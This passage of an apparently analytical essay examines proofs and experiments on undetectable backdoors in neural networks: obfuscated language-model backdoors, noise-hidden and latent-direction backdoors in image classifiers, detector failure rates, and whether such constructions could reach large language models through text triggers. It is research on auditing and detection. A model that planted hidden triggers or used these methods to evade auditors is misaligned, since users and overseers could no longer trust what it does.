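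The theorem also does not guarantee non-replicability. In a loan application, the signature covers the leading digits and is stored in the trailing ones, so inserting it leaves the signed part unchanged. In a prompt, the same words carry both the request and the hidden string, so hiding a signature changes the words it signs and invalidates it. The language-model version therefore has no signature, and anyone who can decode one triggered prompt can reuse the seed in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave even the right definition of non-replicability for language models to future work.

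### Would anyone release an obfuscated model?

Publishers of open language models release ordinary weights, so the theorem's reference distribution does not match the weights an auditor would download. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal training data and trade secrets, which is why many companies keep them private and run the models on their own computers. With an obfuscated release, customers could run the model themselves without learning how it works. The researchers compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

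This argument's claim that an obfuscated model would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs is stronger than what iO provides. Barak and colleagues ruled out that ideal for programs in general. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* attributes to Goldwasser and Rothblum the result that efficient iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of similar size with the same function. It is unclear how much a language model would still leak under that standard.

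Another problem is that the companies with the most to gain from obfuscation currently publish no weights. Kalavasis and colleagues count it as an advantage that outsiders could not reuse parts of an obfuscated network for other tasks, but this would defeat the purpose for developers who download open weights to adapt them.

An obfuscated release would also be easy to spot, because an auditor who expected the regular layers of a language model would instead find an enormous tangle of logic gates. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this difference, since it compares backdoored models with honest models that are also obfuscated. The auditor couldn't tell whether the model had a backdoor, but could advise the user to reject it for being obfuscated. Theorem 1.5 is a good argument for rejecting any obfuscated model from an untrusted publisher, because no efficient audit could clear it.

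Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and consider their main contribution to be showing that the vulnerability exists. They suggest trying heuristic obfuscation, which has no security proof, and ask whether something weaker than iO would suffice. A heuristic version might be practical, but its backdoor would no longer be guaranteed to evade tests that nobody has invented yet.

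### The cost of obfuscation in 2025 and 2026

When iO from well-founded assumptions was new, Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called the result "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. In theory, the overhead has fallen considerably. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that, in one family of constructions, the size of an obfuscated formula with s gates fell from about s^10.9 to s^5, which is still 10^15 for a thousand gates. In a 2025 scheme by Ma, Dai and Shi, the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than the combined size of the original circuit and a proof that the two circuits being compared are equivalent. Using this scheme for the backdoor would require a short proof that a random string has no seed, which Kalavasis and colleagues do not supply.

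Implementation is much further behind. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as far from practical. Its scheme speeds up one step of the evaluation by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, and that step now takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the total running time. Decryption dominates the rest. If the faster step took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10^16 years by these estimates. The scheme also depends on new lattice assumptions that cryptographers have had little time to test.

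The Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team has implemented parts of this approach. Zero Knowledge's newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, based on an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs would hide its inner workings just as well. According to Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the implementation at that time also hid a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, handled only linear operations on the encrypted data, and used settings that may have been less secure than assumed.

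In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (November 2025) argued that the missing pieces are technically concrete if the assumptions hold. These pieces include a practical way to evaluate a pseudorandom function on encoded data. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled the first obfuscation of circuits with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026.

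A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits to represent each one, so 64 bits would hold fewer than four tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 17,000 bits, and the circuit would also have to contain the model's billions of weights.

A separate 2024 construction puts a backdoor in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The backdoor resists auditors' attempts to trigger it, but according to later papers it is not fully white-box undetectable.

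## Do the proofs reach networks that have actually been trained?

In May 2026, two groups published backdoors for image classifiers with ordinary trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues hide a signal in random noise that the publisher adds after training. They prove that, if Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored network from the same network with the noise alone. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Marte Eggen and colleagues, describes a backdoor that strengthens a pattern the network has already learned, but its undetectability is a conjecture.

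### A signal hidden in added noise

The classifiers have an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the embedding into a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each output of a fully connected layer has its own column of weights, with one weight for each of the layer's inputs.

In the construction by Choudhary and colleagues, the publisher leaves the encoder as it is and alters some of these columns. An altered column is

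w + η + ξs,

where w is the column as training left it. The other terms are:

- η is Gaussian noise with variance τ², independent for every weight.
- s is a secret direction, a vector of length 1 with only k non-zero coordinates. All the altered columns in a layer share it.
- ξ is a random number with variance σ², different for each column.

The trigger is a small change to the image's pixels that moves the embedding along s. Each output then rises or falls in proportion to its ξ. In the last layer, the publisher gives the largest ξ to the class the key holder wants, so the trigger raises that class's score the most. Ordinary embeddings have only a small component along s, so the backdoor should barely affect their outputs. If there are several fully connected layers, each passes the trigger's signal to a new secret direction in the next.

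The noise makes each altered column follow a bell curve centred on w. This gives the proof a known distribution but contributes nothing to the attack.

### What the theorem proves

The reference models in Theorem 6.5 are copies of the trained network with the noise η added but not the backdoor term ξs. Even an auditor who knows the trained weights w would have to solve the Sparse PCA problem to tell these from backdoored models. Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves standard Gaussian vectors for the reference models and, for the backdoored ones, Gaussian vectors whose variance along s is higher by θ = σ²/τ². The 2022 ReLU network also relies on the hardness of Sparse PCA.

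For one layer, the reduction follows the same pattern as in the 2022 proofs. A Sparse PCA solver is given t vectors, multiplies each by τ, and adds it to one of t columns in a trained network. If the vectors are pure noise, the result is a reference model, and if they have a raised variance, the result is a backdoored one. A method that could tell the two kinds of network apart would therefore also solve Sparse PCA.

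For a network with several layers, the proof swaps noisy layers for backdoored ones, one at a time. Anyone who can distinguish the first network from the last can also detect at least one of the swaps.

The theorem requires θ to grow more slowly than k√(log d / t), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. Under this condition, the distinguisher's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. The proof uses no property of w, so it applies however the publisher trained the network. The white-box proofs of 2022, by contrast, needed a layer that training never changes.

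### Why the noisy network counts as clean

The theorem matters only if the noisy networks are harmless. Choudhary and colleagues judge harmlessness only by behaviour, so they need to show that a noisy network gives the same answers as the clean one it came from.

Their argument uses the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. If a network gives "cat" a score of 7 and "dog" a score of 3, the margin is 4. Noise that moves every score by less than 2 can't put "dog" ahead. The researchers bound how far the noise can move the scores, and the publisher chooses τ to keep this bound below half the margin for nearly all ordinary images.

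In the larger networks they tested, the noise was far below this limit. Their Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had average margins between 10.7 and 12.0, and for 99% of test images the noise changed no score by more than 0.24. In a small convolutional network, the margin was large enough to guarantee the same answer for only 77% to 88% of images, although the noisy and original networks agreed on at least 97%.

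Choudhary and colleagues also claim that the noisy network computes the same function as the original on every input, but their lemma covers only inputs with a large enough margin, and in the experiments the noise changed the answer for up to 3% of test images. The margin condition also concerns ordinary images, not the altered ones that trigger a backdoor, so the lemma doesn't strictly rule out that the noise makes a network respond to some trigger. That seems very unlikely, though, and the one kind of trigger they tried fooled the noisy and original networks at rates that differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

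### Results for nine classifiers

The researchers tested three networks on three sets of images: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The table gives averages over ten runs. "Success" is the share of triggered images that the network put in the key holder's chosen class. The last column gives the success rate after a defender had fine-tuned (further trained) the fully connected layers with 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

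| Images | Network | Accuracy before backdoor | Accuracy after backdoor | Success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
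| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8 points in its abstract and 1.5 to 8.5 in its introduction, but the losses in its results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The attack works well on CIFAR-10 but less reliably elsewhere. On traffic signs, the success rate had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points between runs.

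ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer each have only one fully connected layer, so the publisher altered just their last layer. The experiments tested the layer-by-layer part of the construction only on the small convolutional network, which has two fully connected layers.

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two cases and did almost nothing to it in two others. It can also mislead users, who might take a recovery in accuracy as a sign that the model is now sound. After one pass, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the clean network's 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

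The three published detectors did even worse than their mean advantage of 0.12 suggests. Choudhary and colleagues ran each one on 90 backdoored models and 90 noisy ones, in groups of ten. Added up over all nine configurations, the results are:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy models flagged | Reported mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
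| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The reported figures average the absolute difference within each group, which makes chance differences look like successful detection. A detector that flagged three in ten models at random would score about 0.16 by this measure, so Neural Cleanse's 0.14 is no evidence that it can detect anything. Only UNICORN may have detected a real difference.

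### Would the loss of accuracy give the backdoor away?

For some of these networks, measuring accuracy works better than any of the three detectors. On SVHN, the noisy ResNet-18 models averaged 94.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If both sets of results roughly follow bell curves, a distinguisher that labels a network backdoored whenever its accuracy is below 93.5% has an advantage of about 0.9. UNICORN's advantage on the same networks was 0.5.

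This test is efficient and needs only labelled images, which the paper allows the defender to have. Its success shows that the backdoor is detectable at this size, even when these ResNets are compared with the paper's own reference models. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only what happens as layers get wider, under a condition on θ.

Unlike the distinguisher, a user who downloads a single model doesn't know how accurate the honest version would have been. The publisher can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 85.2%, and the user's own tests will confirm it. A mediocre score could just as well come from shorter training or less data. Still, a user who compared several models for the same task would probably choose a more accurate one, so the lower accuracy makes the attack less likely to succeed even if nobody suspects a backdoor.

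None of this helps with the Vision Transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points, a drop few users would notice. The backdoor also survived fine-tuning best in these networks, with a success rate above 56% on all three sets of images.

### What does an asymptotic assumption say about a layer with 512 inputs?

Theorem 6.5 doesn't give a rate at which the auditor's advantage shrinks. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that giving one would require an explicit rate for the planted clique problem, which nobody has. The layers they altered in the larger networks have 384 inputs in the Vision Transformer and 512 in ResNet-18. The theorem gives no upper limit on the advantage at these widths.

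An auditor doesn't have to search blindly for the non-zero coordinates of s if the signal is strong enough to show up in simpler ways. A blind search would be hopeless, because with 384 inputs and k = 19 there are about 10^32 ways to choose those coordinates.

The paper's own settings suggest that θ is far above the threshold, k√(log d / t). For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the threshold is about 17. The researchers report values of θ/k from 419 to 1,164, which puts θ at 9,200 or more, over 500 times the threshold. They argue that θ/k does not rise systematically with the width of the layer, which is compatible with the theorem's condition. But that condition concerns a trend over ever wider networks, and three widths are too few to establish one. The condition also doesn't determine whether any particular network is wide enough.

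With θ at 9,200, the signal in a typical altered column is about four times as long as the column's noise. If the auditor has the original trained weights and subtracts them, the ten remaining columns in a noisy reference model would be unrelated, and the cosine between any two would typically be around 0.04 in size. In the backdoored model, two typical columns would be nearly parallel or nearly opposite, with a cosine of about 0.95 in size, which an auditor could see in a spreadsheet. Even if the paper's figures are values of θ rather than θ/k, the cosine would be about 0.45.

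Most auditors don't have the original weights, w. Without them, the trained values may well mask the signal, which could be why the detectors failed. But the distinguisher in the proof has w, so the proof doesn't cover a backdoor that stays hidden only because the auditor lacks w.

The experiments also depart from the theorem in how the publisher chooses s. The hardness assumption is about a random direction with few non-zero coordinates. In all nine configurations, the publisher derived the direction from the way a trigger shifts the encoder's output, because this makes the attack stronger. The researchers show that the proof can also cover a direction that is sparse in a rotated coordinate system. They add that different random starting points give different directions, so an auditor couldn't predict the result without solving the same optimisation problem. But the publisher solved that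 problem on an ordinary computer, and the auditor has the same encoder. The paper doesn't test whether repeated attempts by the auditor would come close enough to s.

### Strengthening a direction that training created

A classifier that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently somewhere inside, and Eggen and colleagues build their backdoor on this difference. In their scheme, the publisher trains a network with an extra linear layer just before the output, then finds the direction that best separates the layer's responses to one class, the source, from its responses to another, the target. The publisher makes this direction sparse by keeping only the largest tenth of its entries. The publisher then rescales the layer's weights so that they vary more along the sparse direction, and computes a faint image pattern that pushes source images along it.

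The attack is narrower than the one by Choudhary and colleagues because its trigger is meant to move images from one chosen class to another. The researchers tested 16 combinations of network, image set and class pair. The networks were ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, and the image sets were CIFAR-10 and three medical sets showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. The researchers also ran the triggered images through the clean network to isolate the effect of the altered weights. Selected results follow.

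| Network | Source → target | Success on clean network | Success on backdoored network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
| ResNet-18 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes → debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 93% → 87% |
| Vision Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
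| Vision Transformer | Car → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |
| Vision Transformer | Fat → background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% → 94% |

Averaged over all 16 combinations, the trigger succeeded 93% of the time on the backdoored networks and 53% on the clean ones. The backdoor made a large difference in some cases and almost none in others, where the clean network was already easy to fool. The abstract's description of the accuracy loss as negligible is fair for most of the Vision Transformers, but the ResNets lost up to 9 points.

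The 53% probably understates what an outsider could do, because the researchers designed each trigger for the backdoored network, not the clean one. They also accept that a capable auditor could estimate the secret direction, since it comes from the boundary between two classes. Anyone else with the weights and some suitable images could also estimate it and then compute a trigger. The backdoor's strength, meaning the key holder's advantage over outsiders, may therefore be small, but the paper doesn't measure it.

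### Why undetectability remains a conjecture here

The 2022 proof doesn't cover this backdoor, because the secret direction is not random and the weights it alters don't follow a known distribution. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings no practical test could tell with useful reliability whether a given layer is clean. They don't know which settings these are, though they expect a weaker signal to be harder to detect. In their tests on blood cells, raising the signal's strength from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the backdoor's success rate from 24% to 97% without any loss of accuracy. At a strength of 1, accuracy fell from 98% to 81%.

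The main reason given for the conjecture is that training, like planting a backdoor, can create strong directions in the weights. For a matrix of independent random numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the range of variance across directions. A planted signal could exceed that range, but trained weights already do, because they have learned features of the data. An auditor who finds an unusually strong direction therefore cannot tell from its strength alone whether it came from training or was planted by the publisher.

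The auditor has a big advantage over someone hunting for the secret in a cosine network, because ten classes form only 45 pairs and so there are only 45 directions to check. It is harder to know how strong each one should be. Training a few dozen clean networks on similar data would give a fairly good idea, but Eggen and colleagues assume that the auditor lacks the computing power, expertise or data to do this. That assumption suits a small company that pays someone else to train its model, but not a well-funded auditor examining a ResNet-18, which the researchers trained for only five passes over the data, starting from public weights. The conjecture would be more relevant to models so expensive that nobody could train comparison copies.

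The backdoor withstood defences less well in the experiments than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that none of the defences neutralises the backdoor without making the model unusable. The detector Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, and another, SmoothInv, could not reliably identify the target class. But clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, cut the success rate for the lymphocyte backdoor from 88% to 35%, while accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%. The same trigger fools the clean network 27% of the time, so little of the backdoor's effect was left. In another ResNet, trained on blood cells, clipping reduced success from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% for the clean network, and accuracy fell by one point. In most other cases the backdoor kept most of its effect.

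### Which honest models should the auditor compare with?

The proof by Choudhary and colleagues uses reference models with noise in their weights, but an auditor would expect weights as training leaves them. Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored layer with such ordinary weights, but they give no proof. Bogdanov and colleagues also use honestly trained reference models, but their paper covers a more restricted class of networks.

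Much can depend on this choice. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and its last layer starts with all weights at zero. In the standard training method, each step changes the weights from any one input to the three classes by amounts that add up to zero, so the weights themselves still add up to zero after any number of steps, apart from rounding errors. The table shows the weights from one input.

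| Model | Cat | Dog | Bird | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As training left it | 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| With noise | 0.81 | −0.52 | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| With noise and hidden signal | 0.86 | −0.55 | −0.29 | 0.02 |

If the honest models are the ones that come straight from training, an auditor can add up the weights for every input and identify the backdoored model with near certainty. If the honest models are the noisy ones, the sums are not zero in either case and this test becomes nearly useless. The backdoored model is the same in both comparisons. (With random starting weights, the auditor would need to know those weights to run the test.)

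This test isn't a sound detector by the standard of Choudhary and colleagues, because it flags a harmless noisy model. Their theorem implies that, if the layers are wide enough, any efficient detector that catches the backdoor must also raise false alarms on such models at a similar rate.

A user deciding whether to trust a download, however, cares about false alarms only on models that people actually publish. If honest publishers never add this kind of noise, a test for it will raise no false alarms in practice and will catch every backdoor of this type.

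However, the test's value depends on what publishers normally do to their weights. Many round them to fewer digits after training to save memory, which also disturbs the sums. An auditor who flagged every non-zero sum would therefore reject many honest models, and would have to distinguish rounding from Gaussian noise to avoid this. If honest publishers also had a reason to add Gaussian noise, the theorem's reference models would become realistic and the objection would no longer apply.

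To prove that a backdoor is undetectable in trained weights, researchers would need a mathematical description of how those weights are distributed. Eggen and colleagues call this an open problem.

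## Which conditions of the proofs does a large language model fail to meet?

Nobody has proved that a backdoor in the ordinary weights of a large language model can be undetectable to an auditor. The existing white-box proofs require conditions that such a model mostly fails to meet. Some of these failures look fundamental, while others may only reflect what researchers have tried so far.

Take a frontier open-weight model, a transformer with dozens of layers that its publisher trained on trillions of tokens. A proof that covered a useful backdoor in this model would need:

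- a known distribution of honest weights
- a hidden pattern that still works when training ends
- a hard problem that stays hard at the model's actual dimensions
- a trigger that someone can deliver as text
- an effect richer than a flipped label, such as insecure code or a harmful action by an agent (a language model that operates software for its user)

The table compares the constructions with these conditions. It includes the signature circuit, although that backdoor has only a black-box proof.

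| Construction | Honest distribution known? | Works after training? | Hard at real size? | Text trigger? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine network | Yes, Gaussian | Only if training skips the layer | Only with a large secret | No | Flipped label |
| ReLU network | Yes, Gaussian | Only if training skips the layer | Unclear | No | Label flipped in one direction |
| Collision network | Yes, Gaussian first layer | Only if training skips the layer | Only with strong compression | No | Two inputs get nearly the same output |
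| Obfuscated network | Only if honest publishers obfuscate | Yes, planted afterwards | Too large to build | Assumed | Any output of a second model |
| Classifier with added noise | Only if honest publishers add noise | Yes, planted afterwards | No bound at a given width | No | Chosen class |
| Strengthened direction | No | Yes, planted afterwards | Conjecture | No | One class mistaken for another |
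| Signature circuit | Not needed for a black-box proof | Yes, added afterwards | Yes | Yes | Chosen answer |

None of these backdoors meets every condition for ordinary weights. Those with the most natural reference distributions need a layer that training never changes and a numeric trigger. The two that can be triggered by text, the signature circuit and the obfuscated network, add a checking circuit to the model, and the publisher then has to hide that circuit.

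In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor for transformers by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that this backdoor is also not fully white-box undetectable.

### The distribution is known only before training

Anyone who has the code can write down the distribution of a language model's weights before training, which is usually a bell curve of a stated width. Training then changes almost all of the weights in ways that depend on the data, its order and many settings, and nobody has a mathematical description of the result.

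If a publisher plants an undetectable pattern in the starting weights, the pattern stays undetectable after training but may no longer work as a backdoor. Planting the backdoor after training lets the publisher make sure it works, but there is then no known distribution to hide it in.

Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming that honest publishers obfuscate their models, and Choudhary and colleagues by comparing backdoored models with noisy ones. Publishers of open-weight language models don't routinely obfuscate their models or add noise to them.

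### Does random initialisation leave a trace?

The best evidence on whether starting weights survive training comes from research on identifying copied models. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, looked for traces of a model's seed, the number that determines its random draws. They fed random token sequences to untrained language models and found that each model favoured certain next tokens, which differed from seed to seed.

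*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Many transformers use units that respond differently to positive and negative numbers, which pushes the internal representations of all texts towards a common direction. Attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, averages out their differences and strengthens what they share. The seed determines the common direction and therefore the favoured tokens.

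The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In small GPT-2-style models, the favourite token came first for 2.6% to 6.75% of random sequences. In LLaMA-style models of the same size, which are closer to current open-weight designs, it came first for only 0.06% to 0.09%. Chance alone would give about 0.04%.

To test whether the preferences survive training, Tong and colleagues gave the same 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model and to later versions of it. For each strongly favoured or disfavoured token, they measured whether the sequences that made it relatively likely before training still did so afterwards. The rank correlation averaged about 0.006, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Chance produces correlations of about that size for a single token, so the trace of the original preferences shows up only in the average over many tokens.

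Li and colleagues could still identify each model's seed after training. They trained 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens each, and their test linked every trained model to its own starting weights at the 1% significance level. They found no significant link between trained models and starting weights from other seeds, even though all the models had seen the same data in the same order.

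What happens in much larger models is less clear. In the 2026 version of their paper, Tong and colleagues call the biases "weak in magnitude" but detectable throughout training, and another summary of that version mentions successful tests on large-scale pre-training runs. Li and colleagues also linked Code Llama to Llama 2 7B, the model it came from, after 500 billion tokens of further training (p = 0.002). But this comparison starts from a finished model, so it doesn't show that the original random draw survived. Li and colleagues leave models far above 7 billion parameters to future work.

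A different kind of experiment suggests that a model's starting weights can affect what it learns much later. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, then trained a "student" model on number sequences written by the teacher. The student often acquired the same preference.

Starting the teacher and student from the same weights seems to matter for Pythia models but not for OLMo models. When the Pythia teacher and student had seen their pre-training data in different orders, the student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 47% of runs if they had started from the same weights, and in 19% if they had not. When the OLMo teacher and student had different training data, the rate was 37% whether or not they had started from the same weights.

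### Why a detectable trace is not a working backdoor

Some training methods erase more of the starting weights than others. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting size, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. The gap was essentially unchanged after 5,000 passes over the data.

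The range shrank to 4.3 percentage points with Adam and 4.7 with AdamW. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. A well-tuned version of gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, eliminated the difference.

Das and colleagues varied only the size of the starting weights, though, and trained weights can retain the direction of the starting weights without retaining their size. An extreme case occurs in models whose embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token, is separate from their output layer. If a token never appears in training, the data never change its entry, and weight decay shrinks the entry without changing its direction. But the model uses such an entry only when its token appears in the input, so these entries can't replace a frozen layer that processes every input.

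Weight decay can also shrink the starting values to about e^−7.5, or 1/1,800, of their original size, given a decay coefficient of 0.1, an average learning rate of 0.00015 and 500,000 steps. The updates from the data then make up nearly all of the final weights, unless those updates happen to reinforce the starting values.

A backdoor of the 2022 type needs far more than this to survive. Suppose the publisher plants Gaussian pancakes with a secret of length 6.3, as in the implementation by Collins and colleagues, and training then changes each weight by a random amount one-tenth as large as the weight's initial spread. The inner products with the secret shift by about 0.63 on average. This spreads them almost evenly between whole numbers, so adding the secret no longer reverses the features.

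The correlation between the weights before and after this change would still be about 0.995. An auditor could easily identify the seed, but the backdoor would no longer work. The fingerprinting experiments found faint correlations in outputs, not weights, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and they aren't evidence that such a precise pattern would survive.

A publisher could change the training to protect the pattern, but the 2022 proof would then no longer apply, because it requires that a solver who doesn't know the secret can carry out the rest of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could persist through training, and no later construction settles this for a network whose layers are all trained.

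### Is the hard problem still hard at this size?

Language models are wide enough for the lattice problem behind the cosine network, so size is less of an obstacle than in the small networks that researchers have tested. Llama 2 7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a secret could have 512 non-zero coordinates, which is comparable to the number of dimensions in practical lattice-based encryption.

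A larger secret also makes the trigger larger. With 512 non-zero coordinates, the secret has a length of about 45. Models of this kind rescale each token's vector to a length of about 64 before a layer processes it. The key holder would thus have to add a vector about 70% as long as the token's own, and do so precisely. Such a change counts as small in the theorem because the theorem concerns networks that grow without limit.

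With Sparse PCA, a language model's width is partly a disadvantage for the publisher, because each altered column of weights gives the auditor another sample of the hidden signal. In the construction by Choudhary and colleagues, the signal strength θ has to stay well below about 17 for the last layer of a ten-class image classifier, which has ten columns. The corresponding layer in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 inputs and 32,000 columns, one for each token it can produce. If the publisher alters all of them and the secret has 64 non-zero coordinates, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.

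The reported settings for the ten-class networks imply θ values of at least 9,200. It is unclear whether a signal thousands of times weaker would still be useful. A publisher could raise the limit by altering fewer columns, but would then control fewer tokens directly.

Eggen and colleagues add that the proof by Choudhary and colleagues assumes ReLU units, which pass the signal from one layer to the next. Many current language models use other units.

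The collision backdoor fits a large language model even less well. An embedding table for 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each compresses its input about eightfold. If the table were random and frozen, Theorem 7 would guarantee a strength of only about 0.02, ignoring constants and any loss in later layers. The key holder would therefore have no assured advantage.

The later layers don't meet the theorem's requirements either. They must not shrink a large difference between two inputs to almost nothing, but the rescaling step in many transformers can do this, because it gives nearly the same output for a list of numbers and for the same list doubled.

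### Delivering the trigger as text

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their requirement for whole-number inputs already holds in domains such as text. But a language model uses the number that identifies each token only to look up an entry in the embedding table. Adding 1 to some of these numbers and subtracting 1 from others, as the collision backdoor does, would turn a sentence into a string of unrelated tokens.

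The cosine network's trigger has a similar problem, because the key holder can choose the words but not the exact numbers that represent them. Some text may move the model's internal state in the right direction by the right amount, but none of the proofs shows that the key holder could find it or that it would look like ordinary writing.

Triggers made of bits are easier to put into text because a document can contain a long string of characters. A digital signature in a code comment or web address might not look out of place. The language-model result by Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that a suitable way of hiding the bits exists.

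Many models also accept images, so the key holder could deliver the backdoor's trigger through small changes to pixels, as in the classifier experiments. However, none of the white-box proofs covers a trained network that combines images and text.

### What would the backdoor do?

The 2022 definition covers classifiers with two possible outputs. Flipping a language model's answer is already serious when the model only decides whether to approve a payment. Getting a model to write insecure code is harder because it generates the code over many steps.

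Suppose the key holder needs a particular 200-token passage of code and each token comes out as planned 99% of the time. If the tokens were independent, the whole passage would be right only 13% of the time. But a single wrong symbol can introduce a security flaw, and a language model tends to continue in the direction its earlier words suggest, so a little control can do considerable harm. The proofs about labels don't show how much harm.

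Only the obfuscated language model gives the key holder the output of a second, malicious model, and the theorem guarantees that output only one token at a time. In an agent, the backdoor may also have to work on altered text, because the agent may rewrite or summarise what it has read before it acts.

### The lack of a theorem is not a detection method

Language models' failure to meet these conditions doesn't directly help an auditor. If a proof doesn't apply, a reliable detector might exist, but someone would still have to find it. A dishonest publisher also needs to defeat only the tests that auditors actually run on its model, not every efficient test.

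Some of the failed conditions also make auditing harder. For example, nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights. This prevents a proof of undetectability, but an auditor also needs to know what honest weights look like to recognise tampered ones. Eggen and colleagues describe detection as a test between two unknown distributions, and conjecture that it is intractable in practice.

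Kalavasis and colleagues consider white-box undetectable backdoors unlikely for arbitrary training procedures. One reason to agree is that some procedures involve no randomness, so an auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights. But repeating the training requires the data, the code and enough computing power, which the auditor of a downloaded language model rarely has.

### The missing honest version

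In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, a client specifies the honest training algorithm and an outside company is supposed to run it. A model counts as tampered with if it came from a different algorithm. This definition suits a bank that knows how it wants its classifier trained and lacks only the computing power.

The publisher of an open-weight model chooses the data, code and architecture. Suppose it adds training examples that teach the model to write insecure code after a certain phrase, then runs its training program without further interference. The resulting model is exactly what the publisher's algorithm produces. If that algorithm counts as the honest one, the honest and backdoored models come from the same distribution, so the distinguishing advantage is zero. Otherwise, someone has to specify which algorithm counts as honest.

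Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestions for verifying the training suit a company that supplies only computing power. They call the case in which the company supplies the expertise "considerably harder to handle" and leave it to future work.

Even if everyone agreed on the data and code, training would not produce a single correct model. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, makes models write in distinguishable ways. An auditor who retrained a model would therefore expect differences from the published one even if the publisher had been honest.

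Many retrained copies would show which differences are normal. If an odd behaviour appears in the published model but in none of the copies, the auditor needs 59 copies to conclude with 95% confidence that it arises by accident in fewer than 5% of honest runs. Training that many copies of a small classifier takes an afternoon, but few if any auditors could afford to do it for a frontier language model.

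The problem is smaller when the model was adapted from an existing one. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports a method that compares weight matrices to determine whether one language model descends from another. It classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs without error, and each comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An auditor who trusts the original model can compare the adapted one against it and search only what has changed. But this doesn't help when the publisher trained its model from scratch, and proving descent doesn't show that the original was honestly trained.

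### Planted or accidental?

Suppose an auditor finds that a language model writes weaker code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. This could be a backdoor, or it could come from a batch of poor training examples that happened to mention the company.

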